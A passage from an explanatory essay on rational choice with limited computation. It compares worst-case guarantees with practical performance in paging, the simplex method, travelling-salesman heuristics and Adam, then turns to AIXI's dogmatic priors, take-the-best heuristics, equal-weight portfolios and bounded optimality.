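of all requests. If the desk holds three folders and it always takes at least 22 requests to get through four different ones, the clerk makes a trip for at most 2/20, or 10%, of her requests.

The proof for her desk divides the sequence into blocks that contain two trips each. A block starts with a trip and ends just before the second trip after that. Under this rule she takes a folder back only after she has needed three others since she last used it. Each block, together with the requests just before and after it, therefore involves at least four different folders. These requests number at least 22, so the block has at least 20, and only two of them required a trip.

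First in, first out lacks the property this proof needs. In the sequence above, the clerk has just used A when she needs D, but under that rule she takes A back because it has been there longest. Albers and colleagues also proved that no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower rate of trips than the least-recently-used rule, and that first in, first out does worse for some patterns of requests. Unlike the competitive ratio, this bound distinguishes the two rules. The clerk can also find *w* from her own records.

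### From corner to corner

A bakery that wants to maximize profit from limited flour and oven time faces a linear program, a problem in which the profit and all the limits are simple sums. The possible plans form a shape with flat sides, and at least one of the best plans is at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in the 1940s, moves from one corner to a better adjacent one until it reaches the best.

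In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs that, with 50 variables, can force the simplex method to visit 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. But on the problems people solve in practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem, as Bach and Huiberts (2025) note in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*.

The ellipsoid method was the first linear programming method with a good worst-case guarantee, but it is much slower than the simplex method in practice. Anyone who chose between the two by their guarantees would have chosen badly. The search for guarantees was still useful, because within five years it led to interior-point methods, which have good guarantees and can compete with the simplex method in practice.

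Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng tried to explain the simplex method's speed with smoothed analysis, which they introduced in 2001. An adversary chooses the hardest linear program he can, random noise then changes all its numbers slightly, and one calculates the average running time. If the hard cases are rare and isolated, the noise will usually turn them into easier ones. For a program with *d* variables, *n* limits and noise of size *σ*, Spielman and Teng's bound grew in proportion to

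*σ*⁻³⁰*d*⁵⁵*n*⁸⁶.

This is polynomial, so it rules out the explosive growth in Klee and Minty's examples. But doubling the number of limits multiplies the bound by 2⁸⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁵, which makes it useless for predicting how long a computer will take. Bach and Huiberts lowered the bound to

*σ*^(−1/2)*d*^(11/4)(log *n*)^(7/4)

steps. Halving the noise now multiplies the bound by about 1.4 instead of about a billion, and they proved that no version of the simplex method can depend much less on the noise.

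Even a perfect bound of this kind might not explain what happens in practice. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) object that the noise makes linear programs unlike real ones. In most real programs, more than 99.9% of the entries in the table of limits are zero, but after the noise none are. Smoothed analysis also implies that more noise in this table makes the method faster, but software manuals advise users to enter their data as precisely as possible. In one well-known test problem, independent random changes of 0.1% to the numbers in one limit made the original solution break that limit by 150% on average.

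Bach and colleagues instead based their analysis on how the software works, which they learned from manuals, source code and developers. They found that every major simplex program adds small random amounts to some of the problem's numbers before or during the calculation. These amounts are about as large as the errors the software already tolerates, often around a millionth. They proved that the method takes a polynomial number of steps on average, under assumptions about scale that they checked against collections of real problems. Their bound roughly halves if the random amounts are four times as large, which fits the developers' experience that larger changes work better. The model is still simplified, since it assumes exact arithmetic and a particular way of choosing the next corner.

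### The salesman's guarantees

Christofides' method for the travelling salesman has its ratio of 1.5 only if going directly between two cities is never longer than going through a third. Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, compared it with several rivals:

- Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest city not yet visited.
- Greedy keeps adding the shortest link that can still be part of a route.
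- Clarke–Wright starts with a separate return trip from one city to each of the others, and merges the trips that save most.
- 2-Opt takes a finished route, removes two links and reconnects the pieces the other way if that is shorter. It repeats this until no such change helps.

The table gives their average results for 10,000 cities placed at random on a map. The shortest routes were unknown, so it compares the length of each method's routes with a lower bound, which is usually less than 1% below the length of the shortest route.

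| Method | Worst-case ratio | Average length above the lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Christofides | 1.5 | 9.9% |
| Greedy | At most 7.5 | 16.6% |
| Nearest neighbour | At most 7.5 | 24.3% |
| Clarke–Wright | At most 15 | 11.9% |
| 2-Opt | At least 25 | 5.0% |

Christofides' method has the best guarantee and beats the other three methods that build a route from scratch. But 2-Opt has the best results despite having by far the worst ratio in the table. A version that replaces up to three links at a time came within 3% of the lower bound, and the more elaborate Lin–Kernighan method typically gets within 1–2% of the shortest route. *On the Approximation Ratio of the k-Opt and Lin-Kernighan Algorithm* (2019) proves a ratio for Lin–Kernighan that grows with the cube root of the number of cities.

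There are also methods that guarantee a ratio of 2, including the one that drives twice along each road in the shortest network. Nearest neighbour, greedy and Clarke–Wright have weaker guarantees but are all better choices in practice. Other methods can guarantee a ratio as close to 1 as one likes for cities on a map. However, *Experimental Analysis of Heuristics for the STSP* argues that they would probably need a ratio below 1.05 to match the best rivals, and that this would make them far too slow.

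The figure of 25 for 2-Opt applies when an adversary picks the starting route. If the salesman starts with Christofides' route, 2-Opt can only shorten it, so he keeps the guarantee of 1.5. He may still end up with a longer route than he would from another start, because a shorter starting route doesn't always lead to a shorter final one. In tests with 1,000 cities, 2-Opt finished 4.9% above the lower bound starting from greedy routes, and 8.5% above it from Clarke–Wright routes, which were shorter to begin with. He could instead keep the guarantee by running both methods separately and taking the shorter result, though Christofides' method took 42 seconds for 10,000 cities on Johnson and McGeoch's computer, while greedy took about one.

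Good test results don't guarantee good performance on other kinds of problems either. When Johnson and McGeoch chose the distances between cities at random, so that no map could match them, 2-Opt's routes for 10,000 cities were 125% above the lower bound. Christofides' guarantee also doesn't cover such distances.

Researchers looking for a ratio below 1.5 later modified Christofides' method to start from randomly chosen networks instead of the shortest one. Genova and Williamson (2015), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Best-of-Many Christofides' Algorithm*, found that the new versions came within about 3–7% of the shortest route on maps, compared with 9–10% for the original. Nobody had yet proved a better guarantee for them. In 2020, Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan proved one for a closely related version, but it improved the ratio by only about 10⁻³⁶. How much a bound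 improves can therefore be a very poor guide to how much performance improves.

### A popular method with a broken proof

Adam is a method for training neural networks that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014. Training adjusts a network's numbers in many small steps, and Adam scales each number's step according to how strongly the error has recently responded to changes in that number. Kingma and Ba included a proof that Adam's average regret shrinks towards zero on convex problems, where the cost is shaped like a single bowl.

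In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that the proof was wrong. In one of their counterexamples, the agent repeatedly chooses a number *x* between −1 and 1. The loss is, for example, 3*x* in the first of every three rounds and −*x* in the other two. Over three rounds this adds up to *x*, so the best choice is −1. But Adam shrinks the step after the large slope until it is not much bigger than the steps after the small ones. With suitable settings, the two upward steps together are then bigger than the downward step, and Adam ends up at 1, the worst choice.

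By then Adam was one of the most popular ways to train neural networks, and it stayed popular. Its users had seen it work, and the proof would not have covered their problems anyway, since the error of a neural network is not convex.

Regret bounds did influence Adam's design, though, because Adam is partly based on AdaGrad, which John Duchi, Elad Hazan and Yoram Singer published in 2011. They started with a bound that, like the trader's, contained a learning rate, and worked out which rate for each number would make the bound smallest. The answer was to divide each number's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared slopes. A number that matters only occasionally, such as one tied to a rare word, therefore keeps changing in large steps. Adam gives old slopes less and less weight, and its proof fails at that point.

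Regret bounds also led to a successful way of searching through the moves in a game. Suppose a gambler has made *n* plays on several slot machines, *m* of them on a particular machine. In 2002 Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer proved that she keeps her regret low if she always plays the machine with the highest value of

average payout + √(2 ln *n*/*m*).

If one machine has paid 0.6 on average over 80 plays and another 0.5 over 20, the formula gives 0.94 and 1.18, so she should try the second machine again. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári applied the rule to game positions in 2006, treating each possible move as a machine. Programs based on this idea transformed computer Go, and AlphaGo used a variant of it. But Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed in 2007 that the game-playing version can take an astronomically long time to find the best move in the worst case.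 The bound for slot machines led to a good method for games, but not to a good guarantee for that method.

The break-even rule for skis has a counterpart in operating systems. When a program needs data that another program has locked, it can keep checking the lock, which wastes processor time, or go to sleep, which uses a fixed amount of processor time. If it checks until it has wasted as much time as going to sleep would use, and then sleeps, it wastes at most twice the minimum. Karlin and colleagues tested rules of this kind on a multiprocessor in 1991, and locks that first check and then sleep are still common. Here the guarantee applies directly to the problem people use the rule to solve.

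### Using forecasts without relying on them

A skier with a forecast of the season's length wants to benefit from it when it is right without losing too much when it is wrong. Computer scientists have studied this problem intensively since 2018, when early papers dealt with paging and ski rental. In this field, consistency is how well a method does when its predictions are perfect, and robustness is how well it does when they are as misleading as possible. This sense of consistency is unrelated to coherence. *Learning-Augmented Approximation for Unrelated-Machines Makespan Scheduling* (2026) adds smoothness, which means that performance declines gradually as the predictions get worse.

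In 2018, Manish Purohit and colleagues proposed a rule that uses a forecast of the number of ski days to decide when to buy skis. With one choice of settings, a skier who can rent for $1 a day or buy for $10 buys on day 5 if the forecast is ten days or more, and on day 20 otherwise. She pays at most 1.4 times the best possible cost if the forecast is right, but up to 2.9 times if it is wrong, compared with up to 1.9 times under the break-even rule.

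Whether the forecast is worth using depends on how often it is right. Suppose half of all seasons last five days and half last thirty. The break-even rule then costs $12 on average. The forecast rule costs $9.50 on average if the forecasts are always right and $21.50 if they are always wrong, so it is cheaper only if they are right more than about 79% of the time. The skier cannot work out how accurate the forecasts are from the two guarantees, but she could estimate it from a record of past forecasts.

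Paging now has a method that gives up very little. *Towards Optimal Robustness in Learning-Augmented Paging* (2026) presents one that matches perfect foresight when the predictions are perfect. When they are bad, its competitive ratio is within a fixed amount of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*k*,

which is the best possible ratio for a method that uses chance and no predictions. For a memory with room for 100 pages, that sum is about 5.2, while the best ratio without chance is 100.

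*Learning Augmented Exact Exponential Algorithms* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Elenter and colleagues that methods with the best possible combination of consistency and robustness can do much worse as soon as the predictions are slightly wrong. Since real forecasts are usually slightly wrong, smoothness may matter more to a bounded agent than either consistency or robustness. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys applications of the approach well beyond ski rental and paging, including data structures, graph problems and market design.

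### When acts change later options

Regret bounds can also mislead when an agent's acts affect what happens next, as when the trader's purchases move the share price. Suppose a woman and her neighbour decide every morning whether to help each other. Helping costs something, but both gain if both do it:

| | Neighbour helps | Neighbour refuses |
|---|---|---|
| She helps | She gets 3 | She gets 0 |
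| She refuses | She gets 5 | She gets 1 |

The neighbour helps on the first day and then copies whatever she did the day before. If she refuses for 1,000 days, she gets 5 on the first day and 1 on each of the others, a total of 1,004. Her regret is zero, because regret is calculated with the neighbour's actions held fixed, and always helping would then have earned her only 3. But if she had always helped, he would have helped every day too, and she would have got 3,000.

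In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) propose policy regret, a measure that allows for such reactions. It compares the agent's total with what she would have earned if she had taken a fixed action from the start and others had responded to it, which gives her a regret of 1,996.

An algorithm can achieve low policy regret if the opponent's memory is limited. The woman could try each action for many days in a row before judging it. Her neighbour remembers only one day, so at most the first day of each trial would be misleading. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no method can guarantee that average policy regret shrinks to zero when the opponent's memory is unlimited.

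Suppose an agent must choose permanently between two doors. One gives her a reward of 1 a day forever, and the other gives her nothing. If she has no clue which is which, any method she uses has at least a 50% chance of choosing the wrong door in one of the two possible arrangements. Her expected loss in that arrangement is at least *T*/2 over *T* days, because she cannot learn from a mistake and choose again.

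The same difficulty affects AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI gives some credence to every environment that a program could simulate, with more for simpler programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Hutter acknowledged in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that no such agent can learn to act optimally in every environment. A program's simplicity also depends on the programming language, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Jan Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a bad choice of language can ruin the agent's behaviour.

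One example is the dogmatic prior. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a day by sitting still and could earn at most 1 a day by moving. It starts with a credence of 0.9 that moving would send it to a place where it gets nothing forever. It therefore expects at most 0.1 a day from moving, so it sits still. Sitting still provides no evidence about what would happen if it moved, so its credence never changes. The agent's credences are coherent and it maximises expected reward, but it may sit still forever in a world where moving is harmless and pays twice as much.

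Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is undominated when all computable environments are considered, because for any policy, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives. Being undominated therefore does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy. They also showed that a standard score for an agent's general intelligence depends on the choice of language, and that AIXI scores close to the minimum under some choices. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

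More exploration can help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks an environment at random in proportion to its credences and acts for a while as if that environment were real. The dogmatic agent would then sometimes move and discover that this is safe. But if moving did lead to a place with no rewards, exploring would be disastrous, so guarantees of low regret for such agents assume that they can recover from their mistakes. A guarantee that the agent will eventually act optimally is weaker still, because once the agent is stuck in a place where every action earns no reward, anything it does is optimal.

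### When a bound supports a recommendation

Bounds alone justify recommending one method over another only if an upper bound on the first method's worst case is below a lower bound on the second's, for the same kind of problem. The greedy method's 7.5 and Christofides' 1.5 are both upper bounds, so they don't show that greedy has the worse worst case. The worst known examples for greedy are much milder than 7.5. The theorem about the clerk's folders does support a recommendation, because it limits how badly the least-recently-used rule can do and shows that first in, first out can do worse than that limit.

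The agent must also be able to tell whether her problem is of that kind, as the clerk can from her records. A bound on growth alone won't help her choose between two methods that have to finish by Friday. She needs actual numbers for problems of her size, including the time the method itself takes. If her choices affect what happens next, the comparison has to include what would have happened had she chosen differently.

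Few bounds meet all these conditions. When one doesn't, tests on problems like the agent's own are usually better evidence of which method will do well, and the guarantee is more useful as insurance. For example, the salesman can run Christofides' method alongside 2-Opt. Worst-case guarantees deserve more weight when someone deliberately chooses hard problems. A company whose website sorts lists sent by visitors should prefer merge sort to insertion sort, even if almost every list arrives in order, because an attacker could send one that is out of order.

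## When do simple rules beat attempts at the optimum?

In tests, a rule that ignores most of what the agent knows sometimes does better than an attempt at the optimum. As Gigerenzer and Brighton explain in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), a dog chases a Frisbee by keeping it at a constant angle in its sight, without calculating its path, and bats, birds and dragonflies pursue their prey in the same way.

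Psychologists call simple rules like this heuristics. In *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) call a heuristic ecologically rational to the degree that it fits the structure of its environment. On this view, a rule is good only relative to an environment, and obeying the coherence axioms does not make it good. In *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) argue that using less information can make an agent more accurate. They reject the view, which most researchers had held, that heuristics are second-best solutions that save effort but lose accuracy.

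### Take-the-best

Suppose a woman has to say which of two American cities has more homeless people per head. She doesn't know the figures, but she has six yes-or-no clues about each city. The table uses data from *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008).

| Clue, most reliable first | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | Yes | No | Yes | No |
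| Few vacant homes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Warm climate | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| High unemployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High poverty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Little public housing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **Homeless people per million** | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |

A clue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs of cities that it tells apart. Rent control has a validity of 0.9, so when only one of two cities has rent control, that city has the higher rate of homelessness 90% of the time. Take-the-best, which came up earlier as a rule for comparing the sizes of cities, has three steps:

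1. Look up the most valid clue for both cities.
2. If the answer is yes for one city and no for the other, choose the city with the yes and stop.
3. Otherwise move on to the next most valid clue. If no clues are left, guess.

She needs only the first clue to compare Los Angeles with New Orleans, two clues to compare Chicago with New Orleans, and all six to compare Los Angeles with New York. She gets these three pairs right, but she wrongly picks New York over Chicago because New York has rent control.

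### A contest on twenty problems

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested take-the-best on this problem and 19 others, including house prices, professors' salaries and drop-out rates in Chicago schools. They compared it mainly with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives each clue a weight and adds up the results. Regression uses the weights that best fit a set of known cases.

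The researchers randomly split the cases in each problem in half. Each method learned from one half and then made predictions about pairs from the other. They repeated this 1,000 times. Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) report the average scores in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Correct with yes-or-no clues | Correct with the original figures |
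|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (uses all clues, treats them as unrelated) | 73% | – |
| Take-the-best | 71% | 76% |
| Counting the clues in favour of each option | 69% | – |
| Multiple regression | 68% | 76% |
| Take-the-best with the clues in random order | 65% | – |

Take-the-best beat regression by three percentage points while looking up fewer than a third of the clues. However, it led only when the researchers had turned figures such as a city's unemployment rate into "above average" or "below average". When both methods could use the original figures, they tied. Naive Bayes, which uses every clue, did better than take-the-best. These results are good evidence that ignoring most of the clues loses little accuracy, but weaker evidence that it improves accuracy.

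The effort of learning the order of the clues is also easy to overlook. Ranking nine clues about 83 German cities takes 30,627 comparisons, by one estimate. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a similar case in medicine, where a doctor can classify a heart attack patient as high or low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heartbeat. This was more accurate than some much more complex methods. Using the questions takes only a moment, but finding good ones can take a great deal of computing.

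### Fitting noise

Regression fits the cases it learns from more closely than take-the-best does, and yet it can do worse on new ones. To see why, one can divide a method's average squared error on new cases into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off the method's predictions would be on average, over all the samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

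Suppose a commuter can take either of two routes to work. One takes 30 minutes on average and the other 32, but she doesn't know this. The times on each route vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, so the noise is 6² = 36. She could predict tomorrow's journey from the average of her past trips on the route she plans to take. Or she could use a single average of all her trips on both routes, which would settle around 31 minutes and so has a bias of 1 minute on either route.

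| Past trips on each route | Error with separate averages | Error with one average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 12 + 36 = 48 | 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 |
| 18 | 0 + 2 + 36 = 38 | 1 + 1 + 36 = 38 |
| 30 | 0 + 1.2 + 36 = 37.2 | 1 + 0.6 + 36 = 37.6 |

With three trips on each route, she predicts better if she wrongly assumes that the routes are equally fast and averages all six trips together. If a burst water main adds 15 minutes to one trip, it adds 5 minutes to the separate average for that route but only 2.5 to the overall average. Separate averages are more flexible, so bad luck on a few trips affects her estimates more. Once she has made more than 18 trips on each route, she has enough data for the separate averages to predict better.

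But she can't use the single average to choose a route. Even after only three trips on each, the route with the lower average would be the faster one about two times in three. Whether a sample is too small to be worth using in detail therefore depends on the question. The division into three parts is exact only for squared errors, so it is a less precise guide to contests scored by counting right and wrong answers.

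Gigerenzer and colleagues give a clear example of fitting noise, using nine clues about German cities. Nine clues can be ordered in 362,880 ways. The order that gave the most correct answers for half of the cities did worse on the other half than the simple order by validity. With so many orders to choose from, the best one for the first half probably did well there partly by luck.

Sample size matters, as the example suggests. Katsikopoulos and colleagues repeated the contest on 19 of the problems but let the methods learn from only two to ten cases. When it used the original figures, take-the-best scored 74% after seven cases. With samples this small, it usually ranked the best clues in the wrong order. This did little harm because knowing each clue's direction mattered much more, for instance that high unemployment goes with more homelessness rather than less. Two cases gave the right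 direction for a clue about 60% of the time, and ten cases about 80%.

With more data, regression can overtake a simple rule. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) returned to the problem of predicting which of two houses had sold for more. Take-the-best did better than regression after learning from 20 pairs of houses, but worse after learning from 100.

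### Where one clue is enough

The relative importance of the clues matters too. Suppose the best weights for four clues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first clue favours one city, the other three together can't outweigh it, since their weights add up to only 7. An agent who adds up the weights will always make the same choice as one who uses take-the-best, so no weighted sum of the clues can be more accurate. Gigerenzer and colleagues call weights like these non-compensatory, and found them in 4 of the 20 problems.

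Take-the-best does badly when there are many clues of similar quality. If five unrelated clues are each right 70% of the time, following the majority instead of just one raises accuracy to 84%.

### Equal shares

Investing is a harder test for simple rules, because the rival methods come from decades of research and a lot of money is at stake. In 1952 Harry Markowitz worked out how to divide money among assets to get the best balance of average return and risk. His method requires knowing each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how it moves with the return of every other asset. For 25 assets, the investor has to estimate 350 numbers from past prices. The simple alternative is to put an equal share of the money into each asset, which requires no estimates.

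In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) tested 14 optimising models against splitting money equally among the assets, using seven datasets. In the main version of the test (described in their 2006 draft, *1/N*), they used each model to choose a new portfolio every month, based on the previous 120 months of returns. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A higher ratio is better.

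For a group of American industrial sectors, the best possible portfolio in hindsight had a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.38, twice the 0.19 of equal shares. But when Markowitz's method had to rely on past data, its ratio was only 0.08. None of the 14 models tested was consistently better than equal shares across the data sets.

The draft's example of the problem is a pair of assets that both return 8% a year on average, have the same risk, and nearly always move together. An investor should split her money equally between them. If she overestimates the first asset's return by one percentage point, at 9%, Markowitz's method gives a portfolio with 635% of her money in the first asset and −535% in the second. With $1,000, she would have to borrow and sell $5,350 worth of the second asset and buy $6,350 worth of the first.

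Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. They used equal shares as a benchmark that any cleverer method ought to beat, but they say in the draft that they don't recommend investing this way.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. Again, no model beat equal shares on every data set and every measure. But the number of statistically significant wins on the Sharpe ratio rose from 5 in the original study to 19, out of 72 comparisons. They counted wins at the 10% level, so luck alone might produce about seven.

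They also let the models use all the past data available at each point instead of only the last ten years. For 21 portfolios of American stocks, Markowitz's method then had a ratio of 0.37, compared with 0.19 for equal shares, with at most 41 years of data. On the sector portfolios it still did worse, with a ratio of 0.12 compared with 0.22. The figure of 250 years therefore doesn't apply generally, because the amount of data an investor needs depends on how much better the best portfolio is than equal shares, and this varies between sets of assets.

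### Was regression ever the optimum?

These contests compare simple rules with methods that optimise the fit to past data, which is different from making the best prediction from a small sample. A Bayesian would combine the sample with her prior credences, whereas ordinary regression in effect has no prior. If regression loses to take-the-best, that is a reason to avoid using regression on small samples, but it does not show that a simple rule has beaten the optimum.

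The commuter can do better than either of her two methods if she knows from other journeys that pairs of routes usually differ by about two minutes. She should start from the overall average and move towards the average for the route she is taking, going further the more trips she has recorded. After three trips on each route, she should move one seventh of the way, which gives an error of 42.9, compared with 43 and 48 for the other methods. After 18 trips on each, she should move halfway, which gives an error of 37.5, compared with 38 for both of the others.

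Parpart and colleagues prove something similar about heuristics. Their prior assumes that each clue's direction is known and that its weight is probably close to zero. If the prior is very weak, the result is close to ordinary regression. As the prior gets stronger, the data influence the weights less, and the weights all shrink while their ratios approach one. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, the ratios equal one and the agent is just counting clues.

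To get take-the-best, Parpart and colleagues use another prior, which makes the agent ignore overlap between clues. For example, high poverty and high unemployment often occur together, so the second adds little to the first. Regression takes this into account, but an agent whose prior is infinitely strong judges each clue on its own record. She is using take-the-best if she then follows the single strongest clue, and counting clues if she follows the majority. The prior explains why take-the-best ignores overlap, but they had to add a separate rule to make the agent follow only one clue.

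They then tried priors of different strengths on the 20 problems from the original contest, and a prior of medium strength did better than the heuristic on every one. They conclude that ignoring information is rarely, if ever, the best an agent can do, and that heuristics succeed when their built-in assumptions roughly match the environment.

This convincingly answers the strongest claim made for heuristics. Parpart and colleagues quote Gigerenzer and Brighton as saying that minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if these took no effort to use. An agent with the right prior and unlimited computing power would gain something, though perhaps as little as the commuter's improvement from 43 to 42.9.

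However, Parpart and colleagues identified the best strength for each problem from results on the test cases, which an agent doesn't have when she needs to choose. She could set aside some of her past cases and see which strength predicts them best, but with ten cases that would be a noisy guide. The portfolio study illustrates the risk. One of its Bayesian models pulled its estimates of returns towards a common value, much as the commuter does. In the 2006 draft, it had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal shares on all but one of the data sets reported, because it didn't pull the estimates far enough.

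### Knowing which environment one is in

Both sides can accept that take-the-best works well in some environments and badly in others. An agent can use that as advice only if she knows which kind she is in. In an experiment described by Gigerenzer and colleagues, Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto tested whether people can learn this. Participants used six clues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. For one group, take-the-best gave the right answer about 90% of the time, and for another group a weighted sum of the clues did. Once participants began getting feedback, the first group's choices agreed with take-the-best more often over time, and the second group's less often.

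So people can adapt if they get quick and clear feedback, but an investor gets one noisy result a month and may retire before she can tell which method suits her assets. *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022) proposes a model of how people come up with the rules in the first place.

The commuter has a similar problem. The routes differ by two minutes, so she should switch to separate averages after 18 trips on each. If they differed by one minute, she should wait for 72. After 18 trips, her estimate of the difference has a standard error of two minutes, as large as the difference itself. When the two methods are about equally good, she can't tell from her own data which is better, but the wrong choice then does little harm. Using separate averages after three trips would be a serious mistake, as would using a single average for years when one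 route is much slower. She can avoid both with a rough idea of how much routes usually differ.

### Explaining a rule after the fact

People used simple rules long before anyone derived them from a prior. The 2006 draft on portfolios quotes a rabbi of about the fourth century who advised dividing one's wealth into thirds, one in land, one in merchandise and one ready to hand. A Bayesian can say that this advice suits someone with very strong prior beliefs about the returns. Such a prior explains the rule's success only if it also matches the environment, because almost any rule looks sensible under some odd credences, as the skier's break-even rule does.

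Parpart and colleagues' account passes a test of this sort, because it implied that moderate priors would beat the heuristics, and they did. It also gives an agent a reason to stop using take-the-best once she has plenty of data, which the rule's past successes alone do not.

It has been less useful for finding new rules. Parpart and colleagues suggest taking other Bayesian models and strengthening their priors until a simple rule appears. Their one example produces an existing method, which judges each new case by the most similar past case. They expect a more moderate prior to beat it.

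## Can the standard itself allow for the cost of thinking?

After three trips on each route, the commuter could reduce her error from 43 to 42.9 by working out how far to move from the overall average. If the calculation takes her ten minutes, she might reasonably skip it. Neither error figure includes the time she spends thinking.

In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good suggested including the cost of thinking in the standard. He distinguished ordinary expected utility maximisation, or type I rationality, from type II rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". A type I rational shopper buys the best vinegar on the shelf, while a type II rational shopper stops comparing bottles once the improvement she expects from another minute of comparing is worth less to her than the minute.

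### One sample or seven?

In *One and Done*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) calculate how much thinking is worthwhile in a simple kind of problem. Suppose a woman is answering a long series of quiz questions, each with two possible answers. What she remembers supports a credence of 0.7 in one of the answers, but she has no direct access to that number. She can only imagine one way the facts might be at a time and note which answer would then be right. Each imagined case is a sample from her belief, so it favours the more probable answer 70% of the time. She takes a few samples and gives the answer that most of them favour.

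With one sample, she gives the more probable answer 70% of the time, and that answer is right 70% of the time. She is therefore right on

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

of the questions. With three samples she is right on 61%. Unlimited sampling would get her to 70% but no further, because the samples only reveal what she already believes.

Now suppose each sample takes one second and she gets a point for every right answer. The table gives her expected score after ten hours, depending on how long it takes to enter an answer.

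| Samples per question | Questions right | Points if entering takes 10 seconds | Points if entering takes 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (she guesses) | 50% | 1,800 | 180 |
| 1 | 58% | 1,898 | 207 |
| 3 | 61% | 1,699 | 214 |
| 7 | 65% | 1,376 | 219 |
| Unlimited | 70% | 0 | 0 |

One sample is best when entering an answer takes as long as ten samples. When it takes as long as a hundred, seven is best, though she would score only about a point lower with five or nine. If entering an answer took one second, she should guess without taking any samples. In 100 seconds she could guess 100 answers and get about 50 right. If she took one sample per question, she would have time for only 50 questions, so she couldn't do better even if she got them all right.

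Vul and colleagues assume that the agent faces questions that vary in difficulty, with every credence between 0.5 and 1 equally common. One sample then gives 67% accuracy and unlimited sampling gives 75%, so the first sample provides two thirds of the possible gain over guessing. They also tried rules that stop sampling once one answer is far enough ahead, and these used about as few samples.

They think this may explain how people make many judgements. In one experiment, people predicted the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. Their answers were spread about as widely as a well-informed Bayesian's credences, as if each person had drawn a sample or two instead of calculating the best estimate. Differences in what people know about cakes could also produce this spread. But repeated guesses by the same person have partly independent errors, which are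 harder to explain that way.

### What a computation is worth

The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's choice, minus its cost. The quiz player's first sample raises her accuracy from 50% to 58%. A second sample leaves it at 58%, because it either agrees with the first and changes nothing, or disagrees and forces her to toss a coin. The second sample is therefore worthless unless she goes on to take a third.

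A simple rule for when to stop thinking is to consider one computation at a time and stop when the next isn't worth the effort. An agent who follows this rule will stop after one sample even when seven would be best. To avoid this, she has to consider whole series of computations, which takes more thought.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, use a locked safe to illustrate why ordinary decision theory can't value computations. The safe contains a secret number worth $1,000,000 to the agent, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't change her credences about the secret, so by the usual calculation it is worth nothing. But if she can try one combination a second, knowing those digits reduces the longest possible search from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

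### The best program for a machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) argues that type II rationality is still too demanding a standard. Its example is a chess computer with a time limit for each move. A type II rational computer would run whichever calculation leads to the best move within that limit. Some short calculation usually does end in the best move, if only by luck. But choosing that calculation reliably would require knowing which move is best, so the new standard is about as hard to meet as the old one.

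Russell and Subramanian therefore evaluate programs instead of single decisions. A program is bounded optimal if it has the highest expected utility of all the programs that a given machine can run in a given set of environments. In symbols, the best program is

*l*\* = the *l* in *L*(*M*) that maximises *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*),

where *L*(*M*) is the set of programs that machine *M* can run, *E* is a set of environments with a probability for each, and *V* is the expected utility of running the program on that machine in those environments. The cost of thinking needs no separate term, because a program that thinks for too long acts too late. As the psychologist Tom Griffiths points out in a short essay for Edge, a decision to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

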